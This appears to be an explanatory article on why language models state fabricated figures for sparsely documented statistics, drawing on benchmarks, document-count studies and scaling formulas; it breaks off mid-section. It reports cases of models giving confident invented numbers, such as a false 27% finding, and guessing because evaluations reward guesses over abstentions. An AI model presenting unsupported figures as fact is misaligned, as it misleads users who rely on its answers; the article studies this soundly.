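# Why language models fabricate specific figures for sparsely documented questions

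## What a fabricated figure is and how a model produces a number

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them for statistics such as a literacy rate, an income limit or the size of an effect in a study. The answer is usually right when thousands of documents contain the figure. A model often gives a precise but wrong number when the figure is *sparsely documented*, meaning that few documents record it or that it appears in a form, such as a report table, that training data capture badly. Researchers call any confident falsehood from a model a hallucination. A *fabricated figure* is a type of hallucination in which the model states as fact a specific number that neither its training data nor any source it has retrieved supports.

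In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Sam Illingworth describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper that Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. Claude's summary got the year wrong and said the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative and did not look at memory, and 27% appears nowhere in it. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol, then studied the participants' poems to learn how people understood environmental change. Illingworth noticed the false finding only because the paper was familiar. Other readers would have found the summary as confident in tone as an abstract, and a percentage is "the kind of detail that makes a sentence feel checked". Illingworth does not say whether Claude had the paper's text, but nothing supported the number either way. Illingworth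 adds that newer models do much better in everyday use and have more or less stopped supplying references that do not exist.

### What training puts into the model

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, it works through a very large body of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability in future. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, so a sentence with a wrong literacy rate trains the model in the same way as one with the correct rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses this lack of labels, explaining that the model gets only positive examples of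 fluent language and has to approximate the whole distribution of text from them.

A database query for a missing record returns an empty result, but a model has no empty result to return. Its probabilities for the next token always add up to one, so some token is always the most likely.

*Post-training* then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good answers. During this stage, developers can teach the model to reply that it does not know (an *abstention*). Many assistants can also search the web or read documents that the user supplies. Without either, the model answers from its parameters alone, which researchers call *closed-book* answering. This is the simplest setting for studying how a model produces a number.

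### How the digits come out

Suppose a model is given the invented prompt "The literacy rate of district X in 2019 was", and one sentence in its training text gives that rate. Training on that sentence pushed the model's parameters slightly towards the right digits. Training on thousands of sentences about other districts pushed them towards the usual form of a literacy rate, which is two digits, a decimal point and one more digit, with the first digit more often a 6 or a 7 than a 2.

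The model now produces the figure piece by piece. It gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.4, and the program writes 6. With the 6 in place, the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, in which 3 leads with 0.15. A decimal point follows almost for certain. For the last digit 7 leads with 0.12. (All these probabilities are invented.) The probability of the whole figure is the product of the steps:

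0.4 × 0.15 × 1 × 0.12 = 0.0072

That is under 1%. If thousands of documents had carried the figure, the same steps might look like the right-hand column here.

| Token | One document carries the figure | Thousands carry it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.997 |
| . | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.996 |
| Whole figure | 0.0072 | 0.99 |

Either way, the output is "The literacy rate of district X in 2019 was 63.7%", and a reader cannot tell from the sentence which column it came from.

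In the left-hand column, the last digit has a probability of 0.12, which reflects almost no information, since a blind choice among ten digits would give each 0.10. The model writes a decimal because literacy rates are written with one, so the precision is not evidence that it has learned anything about district X. The first digit does carry some information, since rates in the sixties are common. The statement "somewhere in the sixties" has a probability of 0.4, more than fifty times that of 63.7. The model could therefore give a sensible vague answer, but the form of the sentence makes that less likely. After the words "The literacy rate of district X in 2019 was", documents almost always continue with a number, so the model can predict with near certainty that a number comes next while hardly being able to predict which one. In a conversation, the chance to abstain comes earlier, at the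 first words of the reply, when "I do not have that figure" is still a possible alternative to "The literacy rate".

Such probabilities are chances of being right only to the extent that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated or implied confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, figures to which it gives a probability of 0.0072 would be correct about once in 140 times.

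Only some real models split numbers into single digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Chinese Qwen models do, while newer versions of Meta's Llama and OpenAI's latest open models have a separate token for every number of one to three digits. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measured token counts on two Claude models that are consistent with three-digit groups. A model that groups digits this way produces "63" in one step, with a probability of 0.06 in the invented case, and the product is the same.

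The program that runs the model often draws each token at random, weighted by the probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one. If the distribution is flat, repeating the question then tends to produce different answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word confabulation for this pattern, in which a model answers without enough knowledge and its answers contradict one another across attempts. A fabricated figure can also stay the same. If the program always takes the most probable token, it will give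 district X a literacy rate of 63.7% every time anyone asks, but the figure will be no better supported.

### Where the figure exists, and what the model should reply

What a closed-book model ought to write depends on where, if anywhere, the figure exists.

If a figure is widely published, a model should give it, and models seldom fail to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the capitals of countries as the typical example of facts that appear repeatedly in training data and that models rarely get wrong. A national census total is a similar kind of fact.

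A figure that appears in only one or two places is harder for a model to get right. In a 2025 British trial, Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked several commercial chatbots and search tools for Britain's gross domestic product in 1973. They assumed that only a few specialised websites would hold a number from before the internet. Most of the systems got it wrong or refused to answer, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*. A model without search may well have learned enough about such a figure, or about the years on either side, to estimate a range. It should then give a labelled estimate, such as "probably in the sixties, but I do not have the exact rate". If the model produces the exact figure with high probability, it should give that figure.

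Many official statistics exist only in a table or a database. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, built a test of 100 questions about Nigeria's population and health, 81 of which have answers that come from a single survey report. They attribute the poor results to web text, which covers everyday Nigerian culture well but contains little of the country's statistical record. Tables are also hard for a model trained on running text to learn from, because each cell holds only a number, and its district and year appear elsewhere on the page. A figure in a database may not appear on any page until someone runs a query. In these cases, a model answering from memory should say "I do not know" and preferably name the office that would have the figure. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund, report that ordinary chatbots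 frequently supply "dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". They propose that the model write a database query to retrieve the number instead of generating it.

Some figures have never been measured, such as the effect of Illingworth's workshops on memory. The right reply is "no such statistic is published", which is the most demanding of the four replies because it makes a claim about the world, while "I do not know" describes only the model's knowledge. A closed-book model has little basis for judging whether a figure missing from its training text exists elsewhere. If it says that a statistic does not exist when a ministry has it in a spreadsheet, it has produced another falsehood. Illingworth's case is easy with the paper in hand, because the text shows that the study did not look at memory.

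### Wrong numbers that are not fabricated

A wrong number can be a real figure from another year or state rather than a fabrication, so marking answers right or wrong is not enough to identify fabricated figures. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both closed-book, for three income limits of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Feng asked each question twice and compared every answer, in a fixed order, with the state's current limit, the same limit under another reporting convention, the state's limits in earlier years, some federal thresholds, and the current limits of other states. Feng counted a number as unsupported only if it matched none of these.

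Claude gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's limit for parents. That was wrong for 2025, but it was Oklahoma's limit in 2018, so the answer may be *outdated*, meaning that it has a source but needs a date. Because 41% is also Iowa's current limit, nobody can tell for certain from the number alone whether Claude was reproducing Oklahoma's old limit, Iowa's current one, or neither. On the question about parents, Claude gave the same outdated value in both attempts for 12 of the 51 jurisdictions, and GPT did so for 13. They repeated an unsupported number for only 2 and 5 jurisdictions, respectively. These counts probably understate fabrication, because they exclude answers that changed between attempts, and many of those would be expected to be fabricated. Models that use search can still give outdated figures. In the British trial, the errors came mainly from old web pages with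 superseded figures.

With a *misread source*, the number is real and current, but the answer attaches it to the wrong thing or omits a condition it needs. For example, some Medicaid limits include an allowance of five percentage points and others do not, so a model that confuses the two conventions is off by exactly five points. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) lists what a figure can lose when an AI system passes it to the user: the period it refers to, a footnote about a revision, and the notes on method. A reader can correct such an error by opening the source.

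By contrast, Claude's answer of 218% for Indiana counts as fabricated, wherever the digits came from, because no record that Feng checked supports it for Indiana. The figure equals Kentucky's limit, but Indiana had no such limit in any year from 2018 to 2025.

Finally, an *honest estimate* can contain the same digits as a fabricated figure, but it is presented as a guess. "My guess would be about 64%, going by similar districts" is a fair answer even if the true rate is 58%. A model that answers "The rate was 63.7%" has fabricated the figure, even if it happens to be correct, because nothing the model had learned singled out that value.

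### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why the unsupported number appears. One explanation is that the figure was too rare in the training data for the model to learn it. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that facts without repeated support make errors unavoidable in pretraining. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that the best models have stored most such facts but fail to recall them when the question differs from the text in which they learned them. Others try to explain the wrong value itself. They suggest that the model draws on similar numbers, such as another state's limit, or on digits that are common in its training text, a habit that *Benford's Curse* (2025) investigates. Kalai and colleagues also argue that models guess because the tests developers use to judge them give full marks for a lucky guess and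 none for an abstention.

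## How accuracy falls from well-known figures to obscure ones

Any explanation has to account for the measured range in models' accuracy, from statistics they reproduce almost perfectly to statistics they nearly always get wrong.

### Series that a model knows almost exactly

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) examined whether economists can trust a model's "forecasts" of years its training data already cover. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023, the name of a series and a date, and asked for the value. The table gives its average error for dates before and after that cutoff. Errors are in percentage points for the first four rows and as a percentage of the true value for the share indices.

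| American series | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Dow Jones, daily close | 0.53% | 13.01% |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |

GPT-4o's answers about the unemployment rate were off by 0.03 points in a typical month, compared with 1.34 points for always guessing the long-run average. Since the official rate has only one decimal, most of its answers must have been exactly right. Its errors were much larger for months after October 2023, which indicates that the earlier accuracy came from memory and not from economic reasoning.

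Accuracy can vary even within a well-known series. GPT-4o's average error for the monthly change in the number of American jobs was 66% over the whole period, but 0.00% for the nine years before October 2023. The 66% exaggerates the older misses, because a small miss is a large percentage in a month when employment barely changed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that the training text covers recent years more densely. GPT-4o was less accurate on foreign inflation than on American inflation, with average errors of 0.06 percentage points for the euro area, 0.24 for Japan, 0.36 for Britain and 0.58 for China. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had also memorised the American series, but with larger errors of 0.39 points for inflation and 2% for the S&P 500.

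Share prices of individual companies include more obscure figures. Lopez-Lira and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by market value and asked GPT-4o for month-end prices. Over the whole period before the cutoff, its average error was 11% for the largest companies and 25% for the smallest. From 2014 on, the errors were 3% and 15%, and they rose from each group to the next smaller one. This is a cleaner comparison than one between unemployment and, say, literacy, because the kind of figure and the wording of the question stay the same as the companies become less prominent.

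Company size is an imperfect stand-in for the number of documents that carry a price, which nobody counted. GPT-4o missed Meta's share price by 0.4% on average and Apple's by 36%, even though Apple is also well known. Apple's prices in the test go back to 1990 and Meta's only to 2012, so the older years may have raised Apple's average error. Share splits may also have contributed, because an old Apple price exists both as traders paid it and as data providers later adjusted it. An answer that gave the version the test didn't use would be a real number in the wrong place, like some of the Medicaid limits that Feng examined.

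### The same questions about three countries

Researchers had already found similar differences in accuracy between countries. WorldBench (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) is a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions, on World Bank indicators such as literacy rates in more than 180 countries. According to *BRoverbs* (2025), a paper on Portuguese proverbs that reviews earlier tests of this kind, models made notably more errors on lower-income countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa. *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of more than 23,000 questions about notable events, also found that accuracy rises with a country's GDP and level of development. In *ListQA* (2026), where the answers are lists of facts, models of every size did worst on African and Asian subjects.

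A model can fail on a question about Nigeria because it handles the language badly or because it lacks the fact. Afolabi and colleagues designed NaijaFacts to distinguish these causes. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The team asked each question in all five languages about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, for a total of 1,500 questions per model. They took the correct answers from each country's official statistics. The eight models were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3, Kimi K2.5 and two small models adapted to African languages. Claude Opus 5 also graded the answers without human checks, accepting rounding differences such as 89% for 88.9%.

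The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the eight models.

| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yoruba | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

In English, accuracy is about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about Britain or America. Asking in Yoruba instead of English lowers accuracy by 9 points on Nigerian questions and by more than 20 on British and American ones, where the models have more knowledge to lose.

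The three strongest models, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, scored 28% or 29% on Nigeria in English, against 66% to 79% on the other two countries. This gap is wider than the average for all eight models, so stronger models seem to have gained most on countries where accuracy was already high. GPT-5.6 had the best Nigerian score in any language, 31% in Igbo, but that is only three points above its English score, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions.

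Afolabi and colleagues also asked the questions in the four Nigerian languages but requested answers in English. If the models had stored the figures but could not express them in Yoruba, say, this should have raised the scores. On average, the scores changed by less than two points in any language. This rules out trouble with expressing the answer, but a model may still have stored a figure that it cannot retrieve when asked, which Calderon and colleagues believe happens with most rare facts. Afolabi and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they infer that the fact is absent from the models in every language.

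The American and British scores are almost equal, which is less expected because far more text online concerns the United States. The amount of writing about a country therefore cannot explain the lower Nigerian scores. Afolabi and colleagues attribute them to the models' knowledge of each country, which nearly restates the result. If rarity is the explanation, it would have to be the rarity of the particular figure, and nobody has counted how often documents repeat the figures these questions ask for.

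Accuracy on the Nigerian questions also varied widely by type of question. Eleven of the 100 are about the statistical system rather than a particular statistic, such as what the abbreviation TFR (total fertility rate) stands for, and the models got 59.8% of these right across all languages. On the 81 questions that come from the 2024 Demographic and Health Survey, they got 8.6% right. The eleven questions about the statistical system account for roughly two fifths of all the correct answers about Nigeria. A correct answer also does not necessarily mean that a model has learned the Nigerian figure. All eight models gave the right age range, 15 to 49, for the women interviewed in the 2024 survey, but surveys in this international programme normally use that range.

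Much rests on one report from 2025, and its recency may explain some of the errors, since AfroLlama, one of the two adapted models, dates from 2024 and cannot have been trained on it. Recency does not seem to be the main cause, though, because the three strongest models came out in 2026 and also scored poorly. Afolabi and colleagues offer weaker evidence, which is that the models did no better on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census, at 9.2%. Only three questions draw on that census, and one of them is about how many population classifications it used. With eight models and five languages, that makes 120 answers, of which about 11 were right.

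### Culture, politics and statistics across Africa

To find out whether Nigeria is a special case, Afolabi and colleagues wrote 118 to 125 questions in English about each of the 54 African countries and tested only Claude Opus 5 on them. A program fetched the correct figures directly from the World Bank and Demographic and Health Surveys databases, to keep figures invented by a model out of the answer key.

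| Kind of question | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
| Statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |

Claude could almost always name capitals, leaders and landmarks, but it missed three in four statistics. A test of well-known facts would have made it seem to know Africa thoroughly.

Across all three kinds of question, scores range from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%. Each country has about 25 questions on culture and politics. If Claude answered nearly all of these correctly for every country, it would be getting roughly one in ten statistics questions right for Chad and one in two for Morocco. Population does not explain the ranking, since Nigeria is the continent's most populous country and ranks below the middle, while Guinea scores 52.8%.

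A model can rank places fairly well on a quantity without being able to give the exact figure for each one. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world and asked them to rate each place from 0.0 to 9.9 on topics such as infant mortality and population density. They then compared the ratings with official data using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the two orders agree completely. The highest correlations were 0.85 for infant mortality and 0.84 for population density. In the invented example of district X, a model might be able to place the rate "somewhere in the sixties" but not give the exact figure of 63.7%, and the NaijaFacts grading gives no credit for the rough answer.

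The missing statistics are all public. Afolabi and colleagues attribute their absence to format, since the figures appear in tables in PDF reports, while pretraining text is mostly running prose. They did not test this, but propose adding such tables to the training data in future work to see whether accuracy rises. Tables cannot be the whole explanation, because the British and American statistical offices publish them too. The difference may be that newspapers, textbooks and encyclopedias repeat the British and American figures in sentences, in which case tables would be a problem only when nobody also writes their figures in prose.

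### Obscure figures in a well-documented country

Models also fail on obscure American statistics, as they should if coverage of the particular figure matters more than coverage of the country. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) contains 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. Some come from local news and Reddit forums, and concern matters such as town programmes and local events. Others come from government data on 34 indicators for 180 counties, with equal numbers of urban, suburban and rural ones. The indicators include the mean travel time to work, the share of cropland that farmers fertilise and the number of public libraries.

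The table shows some of the models that answered without search.

| Model | Non-numerical questions correct | Numerical questions correct | Numerical questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 6.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 27.3% | 6.6% | 77.0% |
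| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 22.9% | 3.1% | 75.2% |

Without search, the models' accuracy on numerical questions ranged from 2.2% to 12.8%. Afolabi and colleagues cite the same benchmark's best results for models that could search the web, which were 56.8% on narrative questions and just under 15.5% on numerical ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Part of the contrast between the two kinds of question comes from how the answers were marked. A numerical answer counts as correct only if it is within 2% of the true value. If the mean journey to work in a county takes 25 minutes, an answer of 26 is wrong, although it would serve most purposes. A small OpenAI model judged the answers to the other questions and was told to consider partial credit. Some questions also ask for figures that, for many counties, may not appear in any document. One group asks for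 the number of businesses without employees in a given industry per 1,000 residents. The Census Bureau's table counts the businesses, so a model that had learned both that number and the population would still have to calculate the rate.

Gao and colleagues conclude that larger models bring no reliable improvement, which they attribute to a mismatch between the design of language models and local knowledge. In their results for the Qwen3 family, though, numerical accuracy rises from 3.1% with 8 billion parameters to 4.0% with 14 billion, 4.9% with 32 billion and 6.6% with 235 billion. One version with 30 billion parameters is an exception, at 2.2%. Size appears to help a little, but at this rate larger models would still get most county statistics wrong. The benchmark does not distinguish a design fault from a shortage of documents.

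### Wrong numbers and withheld numbers

None of the scores so far measures how often models fabricate. NaijaFacts instructs the model to reply with only the answer, and for numbers to give "just the number". The grader then marks both refusals and false figures as wrong. If two models each get 28 of the 100 Nigerian questions right, both score 28%, even if the first gives false numbers for the remaining 72 and the second says each time that it does not know. The instructions also discourage a model from admitting that it does not know, or from saying that its number is an estimate.

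Some of the wrong numbers may also be outdated rather than fabricated, such as a fertility rate from Nigeria's 2018 survey. To find the fabricated figures in NaijaFacts, someone would have to compare the wrong answers with figures from earlier surveys and other countries, as Feng did for Medicaid. This is possible because Afolabi and colleagues have released every model's answers.

LocalBench comes closer, because Gao and colleagues allowed the models to express uncertainty and recorded how often they gave a substantive answer. GPT-4o did so for only 39.8% of the numerical questions. All the other models, most of them newer, answered at least 75%, and several answered every one. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released the following year, had the same 6.2% accuracy as GPT-4o but never declined to answer. It therefore gave a wrong figure for about 94% of the questions, compared with between 34% and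 37% for GPT-4o, depending on whether the 6.2% refers to all questions or only to those it answered. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training data or post-training may explain the higher answer rates, but they did not test either. Some of the wrong figures will be near misses under the 2% rule, or real numbers from another year, so 94% is an upper limit on GPT-4.1's rate of fabrication.

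Small models sometimes reply without giving a number. Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, asked Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, for eight statistics about artificial intelligence, such as patents and private investment, in each of 213 countries and territories. The model reported having no data in 44.0% of the 1,704 replies, discussed the subject without giving a figure in 43.8%, and gave a number or fact in only 11.4%. Hung did not check whether these were correct. All the questions concerned 2025, the year after Meta released the model, so declining was the right reply to almost every question, and most of the 190 or so numbers cannot have had any support.

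Hung reads the refusals as a sign that the model knows less about poorer countries. But with eight questions per country, the ranking is too noisy to be strong evidence. Angola, for example, is among both the 30 countries with the most refusals and the 20 with the most numerical answers. Whether a model gave a figure depended more clearly on the kind of statistic. Llama-3 8B gave one for private investment in more than a quarter of cases, and for patents in about one in twenty.

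GPT-4o behaved very differently when Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked it for closing values of the S&P 500 on dates after its training cutoff. It gave a value for 292 of 354 trading days, or 82%, and these answers missed by 17% on average. The researchers had asked for a "best estimate" and had falsely told GPT-4o that its training data ran to December 2025. A number given in reply to such a request is closer to an honest estimate than to a fabricated figure, though a reader who saw only the number could not tell the difference. Hung's questions contained no such encouragement, but the models and the statistics also differed, so the wording alone cannot explain the gap between 11% and 82%.

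## The view that the figure was too rare in the training data

The simplest explanation for these failures is that a model learns facts through repetition, and obscure figures appear too rarely. Each time a figure appears in the training data, training moves the model's parameters towards the right digits. If the figure appears in only one document, this happens once, and billions of later sentences then shift the same parameters for other reasons. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the *long tail*, the many facts that each appear only rarely in the training data, calls this gradient dilution. It adds that a model can often reduce its training error on a rare fact by predicting a common continuation instead of the true one. On this view, the invented 63.7% for district X is such a continuation.

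If this view is right, a model's accuracy on a fact should rise with the number of training documents that state it. Researchers can check this directly only for models whose training text is public.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues made the first large count of this kind in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). They used two families of models with public training text, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, the latter with up to 176 billion parameters. Their questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections with short factual answers.

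For each question, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer, here Dante and Florence. They identified the entities by running an entity linker over the questions, the answers and 2.1 terabytes of text. An entity linker is a program that recognises names in text and matches each one to an entry in a knowledge base, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" lead to the same person. Searching for a particular sentence would have missed most of the relevant documents, because writers express the same fact in many ways.

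This count is rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. They also discarded every question with a count of zero, reasoning that a zero probably meant a linking error, so the method covers rare facts but not facts missing from the training data.

Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in the training data. The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so these questions were at least not harder to understand.

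The relevant count is of documents that name both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The number of documents that mention only one of them also correlates with accuracy overall, but this correlation disappeared among questions for which fewer than five documents named both. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, reached a similar result with a more accurate count. They marked 400 million mentions of entities such as people and places in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and trained models of up to a billion parameters on the text. Accuracy correlated more closely with the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer than with the number that mentioned either alone or with Wikipedia page views.

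### Changing what a model reads

To test whether the correlation was causal, Kandpal and colleagues changed the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the documents relevant to them, and trained a second model on what remained. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model already did badly on those.

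The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. The shorter training may account for part of the drop, because a generally weaker model would also lose the most accuracy on the questions the first model answered best. The experiment is good evidence that documents give a model knowledge it would otherwise lack, but it is weaker evidence about the rarest facts, where the first model had almost no accuracy to lose.

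*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that continued the training of existing models on text about 50 pairs of fictional people with invented institutions and awards. The text linked one person in each pair to an institution more often than it linked the other. The models then faced a question about two biographies that both mentioned the institution, so it gave no clue to the answer. They still leaned towards the person the added text had linked to it more often.

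Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to numerical facts in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained small models (163 million parameters) on ordinary text mixed with sentences stating which of two countries has the larger area. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the text or less, the models never learned to answer questions comparing countries' areas. At 0.1% they began to learn after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1% within the first 1,000.

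Before the models learned the answers, they first tended to choose the country that the text had mentioned more often. That would favour France over Brazil, since the public training text of the OLMo-2 models mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. Next they favoured whichever country came first, or whichever came last, in the question. When the models had seen too little relevant text, then, they still answered, but without using the areas themselves. The number of mentions is a reasonable clue to area, because larger countries tend to get more mentions, but the order of the names in a question is not. Chan and colleagues found the same order of phases in the OLMo-2 models, which had seen only natural text. The versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas, while those with 13 and 32 billion did.

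Frequency only partly explains what a model retains. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the link between frequency and recall appears early in training and then strengthens. But Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model at intervals and found that it had forgotten some facts that appeared more than a thousand times and had learned some that appeared ten times or fewer. Wording also seemed to matter. For frequent facts, the model did better when the text named both entities instead of using a phrase such as "the 47th president". This may make figures in report tables even harder to learn.

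### How large a model rare facts would need

Kandpal and colleagues also asked whether larger models would solve the problem. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. By extending this trend, they estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people or a strong system built for the task. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 10<sup>15</sup>, which is still more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model. Matching people was a demanding target because they had the relevant text in front of them and BLOOM did not.

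Results from later models support the general trend but not the extrapolation. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity to 201 models. Many questions are about the year an institution was founded, which a model cannot work out from general knowledge. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning benchmarks have shown large gains over time. This fits the idea that obscure facts take up space in the parameters and that better training methods do little to reduce that space. However, the test's design favours a smooth rise with size, because Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six increasingly capable models could answer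 them, and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

Li's results also suggest why extrapolating in a straight line is misleading. Accuracy on a given tier stays low for small models, climbs once models are large enough, and then levels off. On the sixth tier, open models gained only 7.7 points for each tenfold increase in size, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5%. At that rate, a model would need more than six quintillion (6 × 10<sup>18</sup>) parameters to reach 67%, yet GPT-5.5 already scores 67.4%. OpenAI does not disclose GPT-5.5's size, but Li estimates about 4.7 trillion parameters, inferred from the scores themselves. Even if that estimate is several times too low, the straight line overstates the size needed by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

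Reasoning before answering can also raise a model's score without adding parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the sixth tier rose from 16.5% to 46.4% when it reasoned first. On the seventh and most obscure tier, the best models still score only 22% to 28%, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses.

### A formula for size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "Energy" to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", and obtained 8,913 references.

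A service called SourceVerify then looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with published records. A matching field raised the reference's score, a contradicted field lowered it, and a field the service could not check added nothing. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1. Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify, so the other authors compared the service's ratings with human judgements. The service agreed with people in 94.4% of 301 ratings and never accepted a fabricated reference as real.

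The formula is:

quality = σ(a log<sub>10</sub> P + b log<sub>10</sub> S + c)

P is the number of parameters, which has to be in billions for the published values of a, b and c to work. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature, and stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. Smith and colleagues fitted a, b and c to the results of 16 models and obtained a = 1.48, b = 0.46 and c = −5.19.

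Take a model with 70 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, on which OpenAlex lists 1,222,665 works. The logarithms are 1.845 and 6.087, so the sum is:

1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 6.087 − 5.19 = 0.34

The sigmoid of 0.34 is 0.58. For preventing school dropout in rural areas, with only 32 works, the sum is −1.77 and the predicted quality is 0.15. The table gives the formula's predictions for three sizes.

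| Parameters | Climate change (S = 1,222,665) | Rural school dropout (S = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

According to these coefficients, making a model ten times larger helps as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by about 1,600. Even so, the largest model in the table does worse on the rare topic than the middle one does on the common topic.

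### Signal and interference

The formula comes from an account of how a network might store facts. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. A model that represents many thousands of concepts as directions must therefore let them overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves one concept, it also picks up a little of the others. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. A larger model has more dimensions, so its concepts interfere less with one another.

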